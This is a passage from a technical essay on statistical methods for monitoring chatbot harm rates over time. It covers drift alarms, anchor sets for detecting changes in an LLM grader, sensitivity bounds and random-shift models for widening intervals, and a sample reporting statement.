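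The researchers tested the method on a small language model that answered questions. Each step provided one true label and 15 predicted ones, and harder questions began at step 200. The running error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1 supplying the predictions, the alarm came at about step 450. They generally allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for an alarm that might lead a company to withdraw a model.

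For a rare harm, the delay could be much longer. Zhang and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality as an example of a simple upper bound. With 10,000 old labels, it adds 1.22 percentage points to the measured rate, so the developer's limit would start at 1.53%, well above the true later rate of 0.956%. Their own method uses a tighter bound, but about 31 harmful turns still leave substantial uncertainty about the original rate. The running average also responds slowly. If the harm rate stayed at 0.308% for ten weeks and then jumped to 0.956%, the average would take another ten weeks to rise halfway to the new rate. A developer who needs to catch sudden changes should also compare recent weeks with each other, as Pinterest does.

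### Whether the system or the grader changed

If a language model supplies the labels, an alarm may mean that either the chatbot or the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already labelled. The current grader repeatedly re-scores these items, and a betting test checks whether its average disagreement with the human labels has changed. A change in the chatbot cannot affect the anchors, so a sustained change in their scores is evidence that the grader has changed.

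A second betting test checks the scores of new replies for a fall in quality. If only this test raises an alarm, the method attributes the alarm to the system. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set waiting period after the second test does, the method attributes the alarm to the grader. It also does so when both the system and the grader have changed, because the evaluator cannot trust the scores of new replies until they have fixed the grader.

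Li simulated streams of 1,200 items from two datasets, one of assistant replies and one of summaries, using 200 anchors and re-scoring one anchor for every five new items. When a newer Gemini model replaced the original grader, the method correctly reported a change of grader in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never reported a change in the system, but this was partly guaranteed because the new grader was more lenient and the main test detects only falling scores.

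Giving the same grader a stricter prompt was a harder test, because it made good replies look worse. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies and in all 120 runs on summaries. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test on a rolling window, gave false alarms on 75% of the assistant-reply streams in which nothing had changed.

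The anchor test has to be fast enough to keep up with the main test. One experiment used an artificial change of grader, a shorter waiting period, only 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items. The method wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on assistant replies.

Fixed anchors also cannot reveal errors that appear only on new kinds of traffic. When new traffic alone raises the example grader's false-positive rate from 0.50% to 0.72%, its scores on the old anchors stay the same, and the method could wrongly attribute the extra "yes" labels to the chatbot. Replacing the anchors with newly labelled turns from current traffic would test the grader on the new traffic, but 200 turns would contain only about one false positive at either rate, too few to distinguish the two rates.

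## Reporting an interval that allows for change over time

Evaluators often have to report a harm rate before anyone has labelled any later turns. In the worked example, applying the old fit to new traffic gives an estimate of 0.786%, with a typical 95% interval of 0.53% to 1.05%. That interval allows only for chance variation in the calibration sample, and such intervals contain the true rate about 75% of the time.

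To widen the interval sensibly, the evaluator needs some idea of how much harm rates change over time, which the earlier labels cannot provide. They can assume a limit on the change, give it a probability distribution, or check how wrong the same procedure was after previous releases.

### Limiting how far harm rates can move

Suppose the harm rate at each score has risen or fallen by at most a factor of $\Gamma$, so that $m_0(s)/\Gamma \le m_1(s) \le \Gamma\, m_0(s)$. Averaging over the later traffic gives

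$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\int m_0\,dF_1 \;\le\; \theta_1 \;\le\; \Gamma\int m_0\,dF_1 .$$

This requires no data beyond the old fit and the later scores. To include sampling error, the evaluator divides the lower end of the sampling interval by $\Gamma$ and multiplies the upper end by $\Gamma$. If the limit on the change is correct, the resulting interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time in large samples.

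| $\Gamma$ | Bounds without sampling error | Bounds with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.786% | 0.53% to 1.05% |
| 1.22 | 0.644% to 0.959% | 0.43% to 1.28% |
| 1.5 | 0.524% to 1.179% | 0.35% to 1.57% |
| 2 | 0.393% to 1.572% | 0.26% to 2.09% |
| 3 | 0.262% to 2.358% | 0.18% to 3.14% |

A factor of 1.22 is enough to reach the true rate of 0.956%, because the medium bin contributes only 0.17 of the 0.786 percentage points and doubling its harm rate raises the total by 22%. The bounds describe the worst case, in which every bin's rate changes by the full factor in the same direction. They are therefore conservative when only one kind of reply has become more dangerous, but a new model or system prompt could change every bin's rate at once.

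The symbol $\Gamma$ comes from Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis for observational studies, where it limits a ratio of odds. Limiting the change in the odds of harm keeps every harm rate below 100%, whereas multiplying the rate itself by 6 would put the high bin at 120%. If the odds in each bin can halve or double, the bounds are 0.427% and 1.369%, ignoring sampling error.

The weak point is the choice of $\Gamma$. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *TEA-Time*, face a similar problem when they predict how well a treatment tested at one time would work at another. They assume that the passage of time scales the effects of different treatments by shared factors, which they can estimate from other trials. Because data from a single pair of time points cannot disprove this assumption, they calculate how much violations of different sizes could change the result. They report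 the "breakdown value", the smallest violation at which the range of possible effects includes zero.

A harm rate is usually compared with a limit rather than with zero. Suppose the developer has promised to keep the rate below 1.5%. The upper end of the interval reaches 1.5% at $\Gamma = 1.43$, so the developer can report that the evidence supports the promise unless the harm rate at some score has risen by more than 43%. I think this is the most useful way to report $\Gamma$, because readers can judge whether such a rise is likely.

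Past changes between models provide a comparison for $\Gamma$. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 misbehaviour rates that OpenAI tracked changed by at least 1.5-fold, so a $\Gamma$ of 1.43 would be optimistic for a new model. However, these are overall rates, so some of the changes may have come from new traffic.

Changes in the traffic might also help set the interval's width. According to Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Jin and colleagues used the observed covariate shift in 680 replication studies to bound the conditional shift empirically. But a pattern among replications may not hold for a chatbot, where editing the system prompt can change harm rates without changing the scores.

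$\Gamma$ should also grow with the age of the labels. If the harm rate at each score can change by a factor of at most 1.1 per month, $\Gamma$ is 1.33 after three months, 1.77 after six and 3.14 after twelve. Parikh and colleagues prove a similar result for treatment effects. If one assumes only that average outcomes change by at most $L$ per unit of time, the range of possible effects is at least $2L\Delta$ wide, where $\Delta$ is the time since the nearest trial of the treatment. A limit on gradual change does not account for the sudden change a release can cause.

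Their solution is to measure the shared change using other trials conducted at both times. The equivalent here would be to label a more common harm in both periods and assume that the rare harm changed by the same factor. OpenAI's data give little support for that assumption, since some misbehaviour rates rose sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 while others fell.

### Treating the change as random

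Bounds do not distinguish likely rates from unlikely ones. An evaluator who is willing to do so can suppose that the logarithm of the later rate differs from the logarithm of the old fit's expected value by a normal random amount with standard deviation $\tau$. The approximate 95% interval is then

$$\hat\theta_1\,\exp\!\left(\pm1.96\sqrt{\tau^2+(\mathrm{SE}/\hat\theta_1)^2}\right).$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the range is about 0.30% to 2.09% without sampling error and 0.28% to 2.21% with it. Collecting 100,000 old labels instead of 10,000 only narrows the second range to between 0.29% and 2.11%, because more labels from one period do not reduce the variation between periods.

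Choosing $\tau$ has the same weakness as choosing $\Gamma$. In the move to GPT-5.4, reusing the old rates gave a median error of about 1.5-fold, which would correspond to a $\tau$ of 0.6 if the errors were normal on the log scale. These intervals also give a weaker guarantee than bounds do. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) describes intervals of this kind as valid on average over both the sampling and the shift. They should cover the true rate in 95% of periods, but may cover it much less often after certain kinds of release.

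Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, model random change in more detail. They divide everything that could occur in the target population into $m$ equally likely cells and give each cell an independent random weight $W$ with an average of 1. The available data come from the reweighted population, where some cells are more common than in the target population and others are rarer. Because each cell is defined by outcomes as well as features, the weights can make harmful medium-scoring turns more common without doing the same to harmless ones, which changes the harm rate in that bin.

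In the notation of Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, an average over $n$ earlier observations has a variance around its later value of approximately

$$\left(\frac1n+\delta^2\right)\sigma_f^2, \qquad \delta^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{m},$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of whatever the evaluator is averaging. The term $1/n$ is the usual sampling error. The term $\delta^2$ stays the same however many labels the evaluator collects, so earlier labels can never be worth more than $1/\delta^2$ labels from the later period.

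Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, show that under this model a bin's harm rate changes with variance $\delta^2 r(1-r)/w$, where $r$ is the bin's harm rate and $w$ is its share. With $1/\delta^2 = 10{,}000$ and the later traffic, the standard deviations would be 0.016 percentage points for the low bin, 0.24 for the medium bin and 2.3 for the high bin. These are 79%, 24% and 12% of the old rates, so the model implies much larger proportional changes where harm is rare, whereas bounds with a single $\Gamma$ allow the same proportional change in every bin.

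The model's main attraction is that $\delta^2$ is the same for every quantity. An evaluator can estimate it from features they observe in both periods, such as scores, topics and lengths, and then apply it to harm. Zhang and Rothenhäusler take the differences between the two periods in $r$ feature averages, remove the correlations between them, and divide each by its sampling standard error to get a list $z$. Any excess variation counts as shift:

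$$\hat\delta^2=\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right)\max\!\left\{\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{r}-1,\;0\right\},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of earlier and later turns.

Applying this estimator to the shares of the three score bins gives $\hat\delta^2 = 0.061$. At that value, the calibration sample would be worth only about 16 later labels, far too few to estimate a harm rate near 1%. But the bias of the old fit is only as large as the standard error from about 6,100 old labels, so the harm rates at given scores changed far less than this estimate implies. The model assumes many small, unrelated changes, whereas the questions from new users changed the traffic in one direction. The estimator also needs many independent features, and the three shares provide only two.

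The 2022 paper gives a way to avoid estimating $\delta^2$. The analyst calculates $K$ different estimates that would all agree if there were no sampling error and no shift. If their errors are uncorrelated and equally large, the interval is

$$\bar\theta\pm t_{K-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt K},$$

where $\bar\theta$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates and $t_{K-1}$ comes from Student's distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. That multiplier is 12.7 for two estimates, 4.3 for three and 2.3 for ten. This would be hard to use for a harm rate, because most of the available estimates rely on the same thirty or so harmful turns. They could agree closely and all be wrong for the same reason.

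Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) model data collected over time in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* by letting each cell's weight depend on its past values. In one version, weights one period apart have correlation $\varphi$, and the variance of the shift between data $h$ periods apart is proportional to $1-\varphi^h$. If $\varphi$ is 0.9 per month, the typical shift after six months is a little more than twice the one-month shift, and it eventually levels off at about three times the one-month shift. The researchers use the model to decide how much each past period should count when training a predictor. They intend it for the changes that remain after accounting for trends, seasons and identifiable structural changes. A release is an identifiable structural change, so the model suits the weeks between releases better than a release itself.

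Zhang and Rothenhäusler checked how well the random-shift model fits real changes over time, using blood lead data from NHANES, a US health survey. They compared the averages of 16 features and the lead level between pairs of survey years. If the model holds, the standardised differences should follow a normal distribution with a larger variance than sampling error alone would give, so they would form a steeper straight line on a normal quantile plot.

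For some pairs, such as 2001 and 2005, the points lay close to the line expected with no shift. Pairs further apart, such as 1999 and 2017, showed a pronounced S-shaped curve, which the model does not predict. The researchers suggest that random changes may have combined with some other kind of shift. These comparisons use survey years rather than chatbot traffic, but they are a good reason to distrust the model over long gaps. An evaluator can make the same plot from unlabelled features, although a straight line would not show that harm had shifted in the same way.

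### Widening the interval by past errors

The values of $\Gamma$ and $\tau$ are partly guesses, but the developer can replace them with measurements from past releases. Suppose that after each of $J$ earlier releases, the developer applied the old fit to the new traffic and later labelled enough turns to check the result. Each check gives an error $d_k$, the estimate minus the rate measured from the new labels.

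Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues treat the underlying biases as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\rho$ and standard deviation $\gamma$. They estimate these by

$$\hat\rho=\bar d, \qquad \hat\gamma^2=\max\!\left\{0,\;\frac1J\sum_k(d_k-\bar d)^2-\frac1J\sum_k\tilde\sigma_k^2\right\},$$

where $\tilde\sigma_k$ is the standard error of $d_k$. The subtraction removes the variation that sampling error alone would cause. The interval for the next period is then

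$$\hat\theta_1-\hat\rho\pm1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\hat\gamma^2}.$$

The method needs only the previously measured rates and their standard errors and covariances, so it works even if the developer has deleted the old conversations.

Suppose the errors after six releases were −0.35, +0.10, −0.20, −0.45, +0.25 and −0.07 percentage points, each with a standard error of 0.171 points, as in the comparison of the old fit with 2,000 new labels. Then $\hat\rho$ is −0.12 and $\hat\gamma$ is 0.174. The corrected estimate is 0.906%, with an interval of 0.48% to 1.33%.

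In the researchers' test on toxic news comments, the adjustment raised the classifier-based intervals' overlap with the human-labelled intervals from 64% to 96%, but made them 1.3 times as wide as the human-labelled ones. Anyone with access to those human labels would therefore do better to use them directly. In a collection of real experiments with outcomes that were slow to appear, overlap rose from 68% to 100%, but the adjusted intervals were 2.9 times as wide as those from the true outcomes.

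Most developers have few past releases to learn from. The six errors in the example are consistent with any $\gamma$ from zero to about 0.63 points. If the true $\gamma$ were 0.17, $\hat\gamma$ would be exactly zero in about 30% of such histories, and in those cases the interval would not widen. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues propose repeatedly resampling the past periods to allow for this uncertainty. In simulations with only five domains, resampling reduced the drops in coverage, but they acknowledge that it does not remove the shortage of data.

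A simpler option is the standard prediction interval for one more error from the same normal distribution:

$$\hat\theta_1-\bar d\;\pm\;t_{J-1}\,s_d\sqrt{1+\frac1J},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the past errors. It gives 0.17% to 1.65% in the example. This is slightly too wide, because the past errors include sampling error from the labels used to check the estimates, but I would prefer it to a formula that treats $\hat\gamma$ as known.

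Without the normal assumption, the developer needs far more history. If the past and future errors are interchangeable, the next error falls within the range of the previous $J$ with probability $(J-1)/(J+1)$. This probability is 71% with six past releases and reaches 95% with 39. A developer with four releases a year would need almost ten years of checks to reach 95%. Tracking many kinds of harm adds less information than it seems to, because a fault in one release can affect all of them.

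The normal assumption can fail badly. OpenAI's pre-release forecasts had a median error of 1.5-fold but missed one rate by a factor of 21. If errors on the log scale were normally distributed, a miss that large would be about five standard deviations from the centre and would happen less than once in a million forecasts.

Past releases may also differ from the next one. If all six changed only the model's tone, a developer can learn little from their errors about a release that adds photo uploads. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues accept that no adjustment based on history can correct for a drastic change unlike past ones. If a developer checks estimates only after complaints, the errors it records will also be unrepresentative, and probably too large.

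The checks have to use real labels. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which a researcher combines one trustworthy experiment with many studies that may be biased. If the researcher tries to learn both the mean and the variance of the biases from those same studies, the combined estimate is identical to the experiment's, but its reported uncertainty shrinks without justification. The extra studies become useful once the researcher also has calibration studies, where the true effect is already known and any other result reveals the bias. For a harm rate, random samples of human labels from past releases can serve as the calibration studies, but comparisons among several old-label estimates cannot.

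### A reporting statement

The table shows how much the interval in the worked example depends on the method. All of these intervals include sampling error.

| Method | What the evaluator must supply | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | Nothing further | 0.53% to 1.05% |
| Bounds | $\Gamma = 2$ | 0.26% to 2.09% |
| Random change | $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.28% to 2.21% |
| Past errors, $\hat\gamma$ treated as known | Six checked releases | 0.48% to 1.33% |
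| Past errors, prediction interval | Six checked releases | 0.17% to 1.65% |

With so few past releases, I would report the bounds and use the past errors to help choose $\Gamma$. The bounds make the assumption easy to see, and a reader who disagrees with it can recalculate the interval in seconds. A complete statement, with invented details, might read:

> From 1 to 28 June 2026, about 0.79% of the chatbot's replies to consumer accounts contained unsafe advice on medicines, as defined in version 3 of the annotation guide. This estimate uses monitor scores for all ten million June replies and human labels for 10,000 random replies from 2 to 29 March 2026. No June reply has a human label. The 95% interval is 0.53% to 1.05%, assuming that June replies were as likely to be harmful as March replies with the same score. It widens to 0.26% to 2.09% if the harm rate at each score could have halved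 or doubled since March. The largest error of this procedure after the last six releases was 1.8-fold. The evidence supports a rate below 1.5% unless the harm rate at some score has risen by more than 43%. The developer will re-estimate the rate from new labels if the model or system prompt changes, if high-scoring replies exceed 5% of traffic, or if at least 50 of the 200 random high-scoring replies labelled each month are harmful.

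The monthly check tests whether the harm rate among high-scoring replies has changed. If the high bin's harm rate is still 20%, about 40 of the 200 replies will be harmful, and the check will give a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the rate has risen to 30%, the check will detect the rise about 95% of the time.

It would miss the change in the worked example, which happened in the medium bin. To have an 84% chance of detecting that doubling, the developer would need to label about 1,000 medium-scoring replies and re-estimate if 16 or more were harmful. With the high-scoring replies, that makes 1,200 labels. If the developer instead used the old harm rates to allocate 1,200 labels across all three bins, the direct estimate would have a standard error of 0.138 points, almost the same as the old fit's 0.133, and no bias from the change. A developer who can label that many replies should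 therefore estimate the later rate directly.
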